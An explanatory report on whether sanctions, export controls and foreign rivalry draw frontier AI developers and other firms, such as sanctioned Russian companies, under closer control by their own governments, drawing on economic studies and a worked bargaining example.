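# Does outside pressure pull frontier AI developers under closer state control?

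## What counts as outside pressure, and what counts as state control?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of them are American or Chinese. Each country's government wants its developers to be ahead of the other's, and the American government also withholds technology from Chinese developers to try to slow them down. Economists and political scientists have studied how such restrictions affect firms in other industries, chiefly in Russia, Iran and China, including whether pressure from abroad pushes a company towards its own state.

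A government that restricts a foreign firm often wants to weaken what the firm does for a rival's military. But the restriction also deprives the firm of something it needs, such as chips or loans. The firm's own government is often best placed to replace what was lost, and may want something in return. A measure meant to weaken a company's ties to its military could therefore strengthen them.

Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, is an example. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, added eleven Chinese organisations to its Entity List, a blacklist for American exports. BIS said in *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) that ten of them had advanced China's military modernisation through AI research, and it named Zhipu and its subsidiaries in the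 formal rule (BIS, 2025). If Chinese ministries then replaced what Zhipu lost, the listing at least partly defeated its own purpose.

Governments have helped other firms under outside pressure. Nigmatulina (2022), in *Sanctions and misallocation*, found that sanctioned Russian companies gained capital relative to others because the state protected them. Li, in *Sanction Busting or Industry Boosting*, estimated that publicly traded Chinese firms each received about $14.4 million in extra subsidies in the three years after the United States blacklisted them. Both findings concern state help. They don't show whether the state also gained a say in what the firms did, which is much harder to observe.

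### Restrictions and competition

Outside pressure on a developer means restrictions from a foreign state or competition from foreign rivals. The response of the developer's own government is an effect of that pressure. Counting it as pressure would assume the answer to this report's question.

Chinese developers face both restrictions and competition. Zhipu is on the Entity List. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to a separate list of "Chinese military companies", the Section 1260H list, which already included Tencent (Fortune, 2026). From 30 June 2026 the US Defense Department may not contract directly with companies on that list. Lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb expected the ban itself to have little immediate effect, but warned that a listing can lead to restrictions under other American rules (*Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms*,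 2026). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened controls on the sale of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and added a licence requirement for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Chinese developers also compete with American models that are, for now, stronger than theirs.

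The outside pressure on American developers is mainly competition. The Chinese government does restrict American companies, but mostly not AI developers. In June 2026 its finance ministry barred public bodies from buying from 46 US companies in certain projects, and its commerce ministry cut ten off from some Chinese goods with both civilian and military uses. The 46 were mostly defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, and Squire Patton Boggs' *Dueling Lists* describes the purchasing ban as largely symbolic. The controls on American developers come from the US government. The best-known example is the export control order on two of Anthropic's models, which DiMolfetta (2026) reported that June in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude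 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The same rule can be outside pressure for one company and state control for another. When the US government limits chip sales, Chinese developers face a foreign restriction, while Nvidia, the American company that designs many of those chips, faces a limit from its own government on whom it may sell to.

Restrictions are also much easier to study than competition. A listing has a date and names a firm, so a researcher can compare the firm before and after it. Chinese competition has no clear start date and affects all American developers at once.

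### Sanctions, export controls and the Entity List

Sanctions are economic restrictions that one state places on another state, or on its firms and people, for political ends. Many are financial. The US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, for example, blocks a firm's American assets and shuts it out of dollar transactions. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), three economists at the research organisation MITRE, point out in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that leading studies of sanctioned Russian firms rely mostly on this list, whereas the Treasury has used it against Chinese firms largely over dealings with countries such as Iran and North Korea. Because the Russian evidence is largely about companies that lost access to finance and the Chinese evidence is largely about companies that lost access to technology, it isn't obvious that results from one apply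 to the other.

Export controls are rules that require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. *United States Entity List*, a 2021 Belfer Center analysis, distinguishes them from sanctions by saying that sanctions limit the movement of money, people and weapons, while export controls limit physical goods. This distinction is roughly right but too narrow for AI, because American rules also cover software and know-how, including some transfers inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law can treat the release as a "deemed export", and the company may need a licence. During the Cold War, American officials worked with allies and mostly controlled types of goods by destination country. Since the late 2000s, they have increasingly targeted named firms, according to Albertson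 and colleagues.

The Entity List is the main instrument of that turn. BIS first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction, and later widened the grounds to any activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests. The legal standard for listing is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments can add a name by majority vote, but must be unanimous to remove one. An American company must apply for a licence to sell a controlled item to a listed firm, and BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) explains that the usual policy on such applications is a presumption of denial.

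The list began with four firms. Albertson and colleagues now count 3,313 from 88 countries, though they give the Chinese total as 1,097 in one place and 1,227 in another. Before 2018 the US government never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year. Since then it has added an average of 140 a year, including 308 in 2024. The list has a large gap, because a listing does not by itself cover a firm's legally separate subsidiaries. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to extend controls to affiliates but then suspended it, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule on hold until 10 January 2027. Some listed firms may therefore be under less pressure than their listing suggests.

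### A scale of state involvement

State control is a government's power to decide what a firm builds, releases, publishes, sells, or lets its staff do. State support is money, contracts, chips, protection or regulatory favours. People often call a firm "close to the state" without saying which they mean, so this section uses a five-step scale: support, dependence, oversight, veto, and ownership or command.

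Support gives the state the least control over a company. The Chinese subsidies in Li's data include tax rebates and help with land, and a manufacturer can take a tax rebate while still earning income from other sources and choosing what it makes.

A firm becomes dependent on state support when it could not replace that support. Lockheed Martin, for example, sells most of what it makes to the US government, and no private buyer could replace the government as a customer for fighter jets. A large grant to a company with many lenders and customers may create less dependence than a small allocation of chips to a company that cannot buy them elsewhere.

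Oversight lets officials look inside the firm by testing its products or requiring reports. For example, American export officials make end-use checks to verify where controlled goods have ended up. If a foreign buyer on the Commerce Department's Unverified List refuses a check for 60 days, the rules call for adding it to the Entity List. The inspecting state in this example is foreign to the buyer, but a home government inspects a bank or a factory in the same way.

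A veto lets the government stop a firm from doing something it wants to do, such as releasing a product, serving a customer, sending staff abroad or merging. US authorities fined GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker based in New York, $500,000 for selling its products to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese company on the Entity List, according to Radio Free Asia's *Explained* (2024). GlobalFoundries remained a private company with its own management and strategy, but the government decided whether it could sell to that customer.

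The strongest form of state control is owning the firm or giving it orders. *The New Wave of Nationalization*, by the historian Mulder (2026), lists recent cases of state ownership, including British steelmaking and railways and Europe's largest shipyard, which the French government took over. Mulder also includes forced sales, in which a government makes one private owner sell to another. The state owns nothing afterward, but it has exercised about as much control as a government can.

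The steps run from loose to tight, but firms need not move through them in order, and the scale combines two things. Support and dependence describe what a firm receives, while the other three steps describe what officials can demand. A firm can receive a lot even though officials can demand very little of it, as when a company gets large tax rebates but no orders from a ministry. The reverse also happens. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Chinese government introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to the country's industry or technology. Such a ban lets the state block an engineer's travel without giving the engineer's employer anything.

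Outside pressure might turn into state control through dependence. A government that can withdraw something a developer cannot replace has leverage over that developer, even if no law lets it give orders. But unused leverage is not yet control. Showing control requires evidence of a decision that officials changed, such as a delayed release or a refused customer. Statistical studies are much more informative about support than about control, probably because researchers can collect thousands of records of subsidies and contracts, while a phone call from an official to a chief executive usually leaves no record.

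### How researchers measure the effect, and why selection matters

Most of those studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in affected firms with the change in similar unaffected firms over the same period. For example, suppose the US government blacklists one group of Chinese firms but not a similar group, and a researcher records each group's average yearly subsidy per firm in millions of yuan.

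| | Before the listing | After the listing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed firms | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Similar unlisted firms | 6 | 9 | +3 |

Subsidies to the listed firms rose from 10 million to 18 million, while subsidies to the other firms rose from 6 million to 9 million. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first, (18 − 10) − (9 − 6) = 5, and attributes 5 million to the listing. The listed firms' 8 million rise would overstate the effect because subsidies were rising for everyone, and the 9 million gap between the groups afterwards would overstate it because the listed firms had received more from the start.

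That answer assumes that, without the listing, subsidies to the listed firms would also have risen by 3 million. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Suppose instead that Chinese officials had picked those firms as national champions years earlier, and that their subsidies would have risen by 7 million anyway. Then the listing added only 1 million, and the method wrongly attributes another 4 million to it. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes only differences in subsidy levels that stay fixed over time.

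The US government often targets firms because they are already close to the Chinese state. For the Section 1260H list, closeness is the legal test. The Pentagon must name companies that the Chinese government or its military bodies own or control, along with contributors to the fusion of military and civilian industry, as Cleary Gottlieb explains. The pattern is less direct for the Entity List, but Li found that a firm's subsidy in the previous year helps to predict whether the US government will list it. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) treated Zhipu's listing as a consequence of the company's existing closeness to the Chinese government. Any assessment of Zhipu's closeness to the state today therefore has to consider how much of it already existed in January 2025.

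As partial remedies, researchers check whether the two groups were already diverging before the listing, and they give more weight to comparison firms that resemble the listed ones in traits such as size and industry. Li and Albertson et al. both use a version of the method that the econometricians Callaway and Sant'Anna designed for events that affect different firms in different years, so a firm listed in 2022 can serve as a comparison for one listed in 2019 until it is listed itself. These remedies work for traits that appear in the data, but personal ties to officials are mostly missing from it.

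The comparison can also understate the effect of listing. Li found that the Chinese government also gave more contracts to the competitors of listed firms. If 2 million of the 3 million in the invented example came from that kind of industry-wide response, listing affected the unlisted firms too, and its true effect on the listed firms was 7 million, not 5 million.

Careful studies can disagree because researchers have so many choices to make. Albertson and colleagues estimate that an Entity List designation cuts a Chinese firm's revenue by 58 per cent, its employment by 33 per cent and its total assets by 36 per cent, though only 149 of the 1,227 firms had enough data to be analysed. Li found no loss of profit among firms listed up to April 2022. Both may be right, since the two studies look at different firms and different outcomes. A listing that shrinks a firm can still bind it to its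 state. If a company loses half its sales while its subsidies hold steady, it becomes more dependent on the government.

The method is hard to apply to frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers and no large group of similar, unaffected companies to compare them with.

### State ownership since the 1930s

Governments have tightened their control over companies many times before, often for reasons unrelated to sanctions. Mulder's June 2026 article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine distinguishes four waves of nationalisation over the past century.

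The Great Depression set off the wave of 1931–38, when governments took over banks to prevent collapse. The United States nationalised about a third of its financial capital between 1931 and 1935, and the German state took over more than half of the country's bank capital. From 1945 to 1952, European governments went further and acted more deliberately, taking over coal, electricity, railways and steel, mostly by buying out their own citizens. In the wave of the 1970s, newly independent and commodity-exporting countries took over foreign-owned oil and mines. That wave peaked in 1975, when 28 countries carried out 83 expropriations. The present wave began in about 2020. Mulder estimates that governments nationalised assets worth between $239 billion and $544 billion from 2016 to 2026, a wide range because the valuations are disputed.

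Mulder says the causes of the current wave include the pandemic, the jump in commodity prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, climate policy, and the wish to control resources that matter in strategic competition. Only the last is close to what outside pressure means for AI developers. So when a government tightens its hold on a company in the 2020s, foreign rivalry is one of several possible explanations, and the general political mood favours such moves anyway. Mulder adds that successful takeovers encourage other governments to try their own.

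Mulder argues that governments normally hesitate to nationalise companies because investors who fear a takeover can move their money elsewhere. In the 1930s, cross-border trade and lending had already collapsed, so governments had little foreign capital left to lose by nationalising. Sanctions might have a similar effect on a smaller scale, since the foreign investors a government would worry about losing have already left. Russia has seized more than $48 billion in ports, factories and consumer businesses since 2022, which is consistent with this, although a country at war has other motives for seizing property.

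The present wave of state takeovers is mainly in commodities, utilities and mining. A state can take over a mine and keep what makes it valuable, but much of an AI developer's value lies in people who can resign. A government that wants their work may well prefer to hold a veto over what they release and where they travel, rather than formally own the company.

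## Why would sanctions or rivalry bind a company to its own government?

A company under outside pressure may end up closer to its government because officials rescue it, build up its whole industry, or treat its technology as a matter of national security. It may also do so because it has few other partners left or asked for help. Several of these causes can affect the same firm at once, but they leave different evidence, and only some give the state a say in what the firm does.

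### Shielding

Economists call it shielding when a government compensates its own firms for losses from foreign sanctions. Ahn and Ludema (2017), in *The Sword and the Shield*, modelled it as a bargain between a firm and its government. The firm makes a product from domestic and imported inputs and sells it to private customers and to the government. A foreign sanction cuts off some of the imports, which raises c, the firm's cost of making each unit. The firm also pays a fixed cost F to stay in business. Private demand for the product is θ (theta), and γ (gamma) measures how much the government values the product. The government makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to buy some of the output. If the firm refuses, the government can nationalise it at a cost of β (beta).

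A firm with only private customers breaks even when demand reaches θₘ = F·c^(σ−1)/A. Here σ, which is above 1, measures how strongly customers react to price, and A is a constant. Because a sanction raises c, it also raises θₘ. If the government buys too, the firm is worth keeping open whenever

θ + γ ≥ θₘ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sanction raises θₘ from 10 to 14 and private demand is 12. A toy maker with a γ of 0 closes, but a radar maker with a γ of 5 stays open because 12 + 5 is more than 14.

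Who bears the loss from a sanction depends on whether the government could credibly take the firm over. When γ is above a threshold that Ahn and Ludema call γₙ, owning the firm would be worth more to the government than the cost β. The firm then has no better alternative than the government's terms, so the government takes all of its profit. The government therefore also absorbs the whole loss when a sanction raises costs, and pays the firm more to keep it going. Below γₙ, the firm keeps the profit from its private sales and bears the loss on them. The model therefore predicts that governments protect the firms whose products they value most, and these are also the firms with the least independence to begin with.

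In the model, a sanction by itself slightly loosens government control, if anything, because higher costs make the firm worth less to whoever owns it. To tighten control, a sanction would have to change something else. It might raise γ, if the government can no longer buy the product abroad and needs a domestic maker, or it might lower β. Mulder argues that governments hesitate to seize companies while foreign investors can still leave, which in the model is a claim about β.

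Ahn and Ludema tested the prediction on Russian firms after 2014. They combined three official lists into a set of 374 "strategic" firms, 40 of which were under American or European sanctions. Sanctioned firms lost about a quarter of their revenue compared with similar firms. Sanctioned strategic firms lost almost none, and their losses of assets and employees were about half as large as those of other sanctioned firms. State ownership did not explain any further difference. In one case, about a month after the first sanctions, the Russian government gave Bank Rossiya the sole contract to service the country's $36 billion wholesale electricity market.

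Ahn and Ludema describe the firms as strategic before the sanctions, but the versions of the lists they used date from February and March 2015, almost a year after the sanctions began. This weakens the test, since officials may have listed some firms because sanctions had already hurt them. Like Nigmatulina's findings, the results are about state support, not control.

### Substitution

A firm can come to depend on its government, even if the government never rescues it, because its other lenders, suppliers and customers have gone. Organisation scholars call this resource dependence. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) describes keeping several suppliers as a company's usual defence. Sanctions make this difficult. But a government with only one or two capable AI developers also depends on them, and a developer can use that to resist state control.

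Some older evidence suggests that firms comply more with a government they depend on. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, asked Israeli managers how much profit they would give up to invest in an area the government wanted to develop. Managers whose firms sold more to the government were willing to give up more. American defence contractors that relied more on government business also replied more favourably to women who applied for jobs, at a time when the government was pressing contractors to hire women. *The Costs of Political Influence* (2016) reports a similar trade in developing countries, where politically influential firms got a better business environment but lost some of their freedom to dismiss workers. These are correlations, and the concessions were fairly small. Keeping on some extra workers is a much smaller concession than letting officials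 decide what a company may release.

In *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, Sun (2026) applies the idea to Chinese AI. American controls reduce the supply of foreign chips, so Chinese firms rely more on domestic computing power, whose price and availability the state influences. For example, a development zone in Beijing reimburses 40 per cent of a firm's computing costs if it uses domestic chips and 30 per cent if it doesn't. This reliance gives firms more reason to anticipate what officials want. Firms also look for other ways to catch up, including distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation leads to calls in Washington for tighter controls, and the cycle starts again.

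For the largest developers, the subsidies look too small to support this argument. Shenzhen's programme is worth 500 million yuan a year and covers up to half of a firm's computing costs, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). But Sun reports that the first awards went to about 40 firms and that none received more than 10 million yuan, roughly $1.4 million. That could matter a lot to a start-up, but it is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A large developer is more likely to come to depend on the state for scarce chips than for vouchers. Sun also gives no example of a developer that changed a product because it feared losing a subsidy. Evidence of substitution would be a rise in the state's share of a developer's revenue, finance or computing power, followed by the developer agreeing to something it had previously refused.

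### Support for a whole industry

Officials sometimes respond to pressure on one firm by helping it and all of its competitors. Li contrasts this with political shielding, in which a government protects state-owned and politically connected firms. If the aim is shielding, the extra help should go to politically important firms, but if the aim is national self-sufficiency, help should also reach firms that no foreign government has sanctioned. Li found that Chinese government contracts did reach such firms.

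A support programme with published rules, open to any firm in the industry, gives officials less leverage over a particular company than a rescue they negotiate with its chief executive. But a government that supports five developers depends less on any one of them, so each has less power to refuse a request.

Foreign competition can lead governments to offer this kind of support even without sanctions. The US CHIPS Act set aside $52.7 billion, largely to bring chipmaking back from Asia. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automating policy analysis, records that the European Union had its own chips law within thirteen months and that Japan, South Korea and China also committed public money. It also records that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, accepted a $6.6 billion award for its factories in Arizona, while Intel's grants became a US government stake of about 10 per cent in the company. The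 government changed the terms after Intel had agreed to take grants. A government can add conditions to support it first gave without any, especially if the company still needs the money.

### Treating a technology as a security matter

A government can also tighten its hold on a firm without giving it anything. In a 1997 book, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation, which explains how this might begin. They argued that an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the relevant audience accepts this, whether or not the threat is real. Officials can then take measures that normal politics would not allow. Later scholars, often associated with Paris, put more weight on the routine work of agencies that screen, license and monitor, which can also turn an issue into a security matter.

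Officials in China and the United States now talk about AI as a strategic asset. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology", and Vice President Vance warning a summit in Paris that hostile foreign powers would turn it into a weapon. If a technology is a strategic asset, a researcher's job offer from abroad, a leaked design or the sale of a start-up to a foreign buyer becomes a possible loss to the nation. The officials who respond often work in security agencies or export control offices, and they gain authority over travel, secrets and sales.

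This mechanism can be distinguished from dependence on state support because the restrictions also reach firms that took little from the state. In April 2026, Beijing blocked the sale to Meta of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up that had moved to Singapore and built its product on American models. Dependence on Chinese support can't easily explain the decision.

Securitisation theory is better at describing how officials win new powers than at predicting when they will seek them. It also doesn't tie those powers to foreign pressure. An AI model that can break into computer systems would worry a government even if no other country had one. Rivalry helps officials win support for control, but a researcher who finds a new restriction justified on security grounds still has to ask whether officials would have imposed it without that rivalry.

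### Companies that invite the state in

Companies sometimes welcome closer ties with their government. In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on a national AI plan, and the largest American developers replied with warnings about China. According to Abiri, OpenAI wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and argued that a patchwork of state laws could slow American companies down. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove obstacles to rapid deployment and warned that developers might have to move overseas if the country could not supply enough energy.

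The argument is older than the current AI boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

Some of these requests would reduce state control by making regulation lighter. But Abiri notes that Anthropic and OpenAI also proposed working more closely with the government on security, including a federal capacity to test powerful AI systems. These proposals would tie the companies more closely to the government. A developer that asks for such testing is asking for oversight, perhaps in the hope of getting contracts, intelligence about threats, or protection from stricter rules.

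Abiri takes the submissions as evidence that companies use rivalry to escape regulation. That is plausible, but the administration had already said that the plan's purpose was to sustain American dominance in AI, so a company that wanted anything from the administration had good reason to use the same language, whatever its executives believed about China. Better evidence of invitation would be a specific request from a company, followed by a closely matching government measure.

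A developer that tells officials its models will decide a contest between nations gives them a reason to control those models. It may want government contracts without export licensing, but it can't control how officials respond.

### What pushes the other way

A company under pressure can move abroad, and this is a more realistic option for an AI developer than for a steelmaker because software and people move more easily than factories. Leaving works best early on, since officials who regard the technology as strategic may stop the founders from travelling or block a sale of the company, as they did with Manus.

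Another option is to split the company, so that one part serves the state and the other keeps its foreign customers. Evidence from Russia suggests that this is hard to do convincingly. American and European sanctions automatically cover subsidiaries in which a sanctioned firm owns at least half. Ahn and Ludema found that subsidiaries below that threshold suffered similar losses even though the sanctions did not legally cover them, perhaps because banks and suppliers avoided any company connected to a sanctioned firm. The Entity List does not yet automatically cover a listed firm's affiliates, but cautious suppliers may avoid them too.

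Pressure can also make a firm less useful to its government. A developer that has lost its foreign revenue has less to spend on research, and one without good chips may fall too far behind to be worth supporting. Sun accepts that if domestic chips were too weak to train competitive models, dependence on them would lead to failure rather than alignment with the state, but thinks China has not reached that point.

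Some governments can't afford to compensate everyone. Ahn (2022), in a talk also titled *The Sword and the Shield*, estimated that strategic Russian firms would have lost another $77 billion without state protection, bringing the total cost of the sanctions to $173 billion, or 7.5 per cent of Russia's 2013 GDP. The 2017 paper had put the cost of compensating strategic firms for lost revenue at "at least $13 billion", so the true figure is very uncertain. Ahn borrows an image from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which one side buys a bullet and the other cancels it with a bullet-proof vest, but the bullet was still worth buying if the vest was expensive. An authoritarian government can pass much of the expense on to the public, which lets it protect favoured firms for longer. A government that has run out of money can still issue orders, so a lack of money limits its support for firms more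 than its control over them.

Rivalry sometimes leads governments to relax their rules. China's final rules on generative AI in 2023 kept strict controls on content but dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, argues that such leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over foreign ones.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer uses computing power worth $100 million a year, and foreign export controls cut off $40 million of it. Its government offers to replace $30 million of the loss in return for a veto over which models the developer releases.

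| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r | What the 30 replacement units are worth to the developer | 300 |
| v | What the veto costs the developer in delayed releases and lost customers | 120 |
| o | What the developer could gain from its best alternative to the state's offer | 0 |
| k | What the 30 units cost the state | 350 |
| b | What a stronger developer is worth to the state | 250 |
| w | What the veto is worth to the state | 150 |

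The state makes the offer if it gains more than it pays:

b + w > k, and here 250 + 150 = 400, which is more than 350.

Without the veto, the state would be paying 350 for something worth 250 to it, so it would not help for free. The developer accepts if the offer beats its best alternative:

r − v > o, and here 300 − 120 = 180, which is more than 0.

They make the deal, and the state now has a veto it did not have before the export controls.

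Suppose instead that the developer can borrow money abroad to rent computing power in a third country. After paying its lenders, it would be 200 better off than if it did nothing, so o is 200. The state's offer is worth only 180, so the developer refuses.

Officials could respond by limiting the veto to models that anyone can download. The developer might then lose only 90 from the veto, and the state might gain 110. The developer's net gain would be 300 − 90 = 210, which is more than 200. The state would get 250 + 110 = 360, which still exceeds its cost of 350. The developer would again take the state's computing power, but give up much less control. Foreign finance can therefore improve a company's terms even when the company never uses it.

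The state may also be able to impose the full veto by law without providing computing power. Let p be the state's loss from the court cases, lost investment and departing staff that would follow. In the original case, where the developer has no foreign finance, bargaining leaves the state with b + w − k and compulsion leaves it with w − p. Bargaining is better for the state only if p is greater than k − b, which is 100. Officials who can give orders with little loss therefore have little reason to bargain for control, and export controls may add little to the power they already have. A company's sudden need for help gives officials an opportunity they would otherwise lack if courts and investors make the loss from giving orders large.

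The bargain can also change over time. Sun argues that a firm which trains on subsidised domestic hardware builds its software and working methods around it, so leaving becomes expensive even if no contract forbids it. In the example, o would then shrink each year, and officials could ask for a broader veto when the agreement was renewed. A foreign government that cut off loans as well as chips would have the same effect much faster.

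## What happened to sanctioned firms in Russia and Iran?

The United States and the European Union began sanctioning named Russian companies and businesspeople in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and added more names in waves up to 2020. Most Russian firms were never listed, so economists could compare the sanctioned firms with many others. They mostly agree that the Russian government protected the firms it cared about, but they disagree about whether sanctioned firms as a group ended up smaller or larger. They have very little data on what officials asked for in return for protection.

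### Russian firms after 2014

*Sanctions and Misallocation. How Sanctioned Firms Won and Russia Lost* (Nigmatulina, 2023) followed more than 600,000 Russian companies from 2012 to 2020, using Spark-Interfax, a database of official balance sheets, tax records and ownership.

She studied two kinds of American sanctions. Blocking sanctions apply to firms and people on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals. Sectoral sanctions are narrower. They restrict a firm's share issues and any borrowing for longer than two weeks, and most firms under them also lost access to some American technology. Nigmatulina counted the firms that the US Treasury named, their majority-owned subsidiaries, and companies that belonged to sanctioned individuals. That gave 2,857 firms, 928 of which had enough data for her main estimate, which rests on an equation of this form:

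ln K = firm effect + industry-year effect + size-year effect + β·S + error

K is a firm's capital in a given year, measured as the book value of its buildings, machinery and similar assets, and ln is the natural logarithm. S is 0 until the United States sanctions the firm and 1 afterwards. The firm effect removes fixed differences between firms. The industry-year effect removes changes shared by firms in the same narrow industry that year, such as those caused by the fall in oil prices after 2014, and the size-year effect does the same for firms of similar size. β is the extra growth in capital at sanctioned firms after these adjustments.

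In results presented in July 2023, Nigmatulina reported that sanctioned Russian firms' capital rose by 32 per cent relative to other firms. Her coefficient is 0.316, and converting it exactly from logarithms gives 37 per cent. The gain was about 27 per cent for private firms and 52 per cent for state-owned ones. Revenue rose by 20 per cent relative to other firms, and profits and wage bills by about 12 per cent each. The version titled *Sanctions and Misallocation. How Sanctioned Firms Won and Russians Lost* gives the same averages for capital and revenue.

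These figures combine the harm that sanctions did with the help that followed, so they don't show how large either was. They also compare sanctioned firms with unsanctioned ones in the same industry, so a sanctioned firm could "gain" just by holding steady while the others shrank. This may well have happened. In a 2016 study of the 11 largest Russian energy firms and banks, described by Ahn and Ludema, Stone found that news of sanctions lowered share prices in the targeted sectors, but that the sanctioned firms did no worse than the others. Stone's explanation was that foreign companies had pulled back from whole sectors to be safe, which Ahn and Ludema call "de-risking".

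A more serious problem is that the sanctioned firms were already close to the state. Between 2012 and 2014, around 60 per cent of them sold to the government or to state-owned companies, compared with 12 per cent of other firms. The estimate accounts for fixed differences like this one. But the annexation of Crimea both led to the sanctions and gave the Russian government new reasons to spend money on its favoured builders, banks and arms makers. Those firms might have grown after 2014 even without sanctions.

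Several of Nigmatulina's checks bear on this. Capital had grown at similar rates in the two groups before 2014. Firms that the United States first sanctioned in 2016 gained about as much as those sanctioned in 2014, even though the annexation had happened two years earlier. When she compared sanctioned firms only with one another, capital jumped around the time a firm was sanctioned. The revenue result is weaker because revenue in that comparison was already rising before the sanctions.

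Another of Nigmatulina's results suggests that political connections explain part of the sanctioned firms' growth. Some companies had a sanctioned firm as a minority owner and could still legally do business in the West. Their capital also grew, by about half as much as that of the sanctioned firms. Perhaps Western banks avoided them anyway and the Russian government compensated them for it. But it is at least as likely that companies with politically connected owners would have done well in those years without sanctions. Nigmatulina still found a gain for the sanctioned firms when she compared them with these affiliates, so connections probably don't explain all of it.

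### Why the estimate changed between drafts

The reported gain in capital has moved a good deal since the first drafts.

| Version | Firms | Last year of data | Gain in capital, all sanctioned firms | Gain in capital, state-owned firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | about 88,000 | 2018 | 16% | 37% |
| November 2022 | over 600,000 or over 900,000 | 2020 | 35% or 38% | 60% |
| May 2023 | about 679,000 | 2020 | 34% to 38% | 58% |
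| July 2023 | about 679,000 | 2020 | 32% | 52% |

The estimate rose most after the first of these versions. *Misallocation and State Ownership* (Nigmatulina, 2021) used only firms that reported their wage bill and spending on materials as well as their capital and revenue. Russian law requires this only of companies with more than 100 employees or revenue above 800 million roubles, then roughly $10 million, so most small firms were left out. The 2021 version also estimated the effects of sectoral and blocking sanctions separately. Private firms under sectoral sanctions gained about 12 per cent, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Later versions added smaller firms and two more years of data, and the 2023 versions combined both kinds of sanctions. Any of these changes could have raised the estimate.

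The two figures for November 2022 come from different abstracts of the same discussion paper. The abstract by Nigmatulina, which has the larger sample, gives 38 per cent, and the other gives 35. The May 2023 draft gives 38 per cent in its abstract and 34 in its conclusion, and its regression table supports the lower number. Between May and July 2023 the sample stayed the same, but the adjustment for firm size changed. The May version let each size group follow its own steady trend, while the July version let each group vary freely from year to year. This change in the adjustment is the most likely reason for the final drop, to 32 per cent.

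In every version, sanctioned firms gained capital and state-owned ones gained more. The size of the gain depends heavily on which firms and sanctions the calculation includes.

### Subsidies, contracts and loans

Nigmatulina examined three possible sources of the extra capital, and the evidence is strongest for government contracts. After sanctions, a firm was about 5 percentage points more likely to supply the state. Among the 591 sanctioned firms with contract data, the value of contracts rose by about 31 per cent relative to other suppliers.

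The evidence on subsidies is much weaker. Sanctioned firms became 1 percentage point more likely to receive a subsidy. The estimated increase in the amount they received is enormous, but it is based on only 12 sanctioned firms and could easily be due to chance.

Short-term loans to sanctioned Russian firms rose by about 10 per cent. Long-term loans seem to have risen too, though not by enough to rule out chance. Nigmatulina reads this as state help because the state owns most of Russia's large banks. Another economist, Keerati, reproduced the main result on a sample of large firms but argued that banks chose to lend more to sanctioned companies for ordinary commercial reasons. The disagreement is hard to settle because balance sheets don't show why a bank made a loan. It matters for state control because a firm owes officials no favours for a loan that a bank made to earn interest.

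The government seems to have helped some sanctioned firms more than others. In the May 2023 draft, sanctioned companies that supplied defence orders gained an extra 28 per cent in revenue and 20 per cent in capital. Companies on the government's lists of strategic enterprises also did better than other sanctioned firms, and for revenue this status seemed to matter more than state ownership. Both results fit Ahn and Ludema's model of shielding. The defence results call for some caution. Nigmatulina also tested a list of leading defence companies from a trade magazine's website, but she took it in February 2023, so some firms may have been on it because they had grown under sanctions.

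### The Crimea bridge and Promsvyazbank

In one of Nigmatulina's two main examples, the United States sanctioned the businessman Arkady Rotenberg in 2014. In 2015 his construction company, Stroygazmontazh, won a 223.1 billion rouble government contract to build a bridge from the Russian mainland to Crimea.

Rotenberg's firm might have won the bridge contract even without the sanctions, so the contract wasn't necessarily compensation for them. Russia wanted the bridge because it had annexed Crimea, and the annexation was also the reason for the sanctions. Sanctions may have helped the firm indirectly, since a builder with business in the West would have had good reason to stay away from Crimea. In that case the government and the company needed each other, and it isn't obvious which had more leverage.

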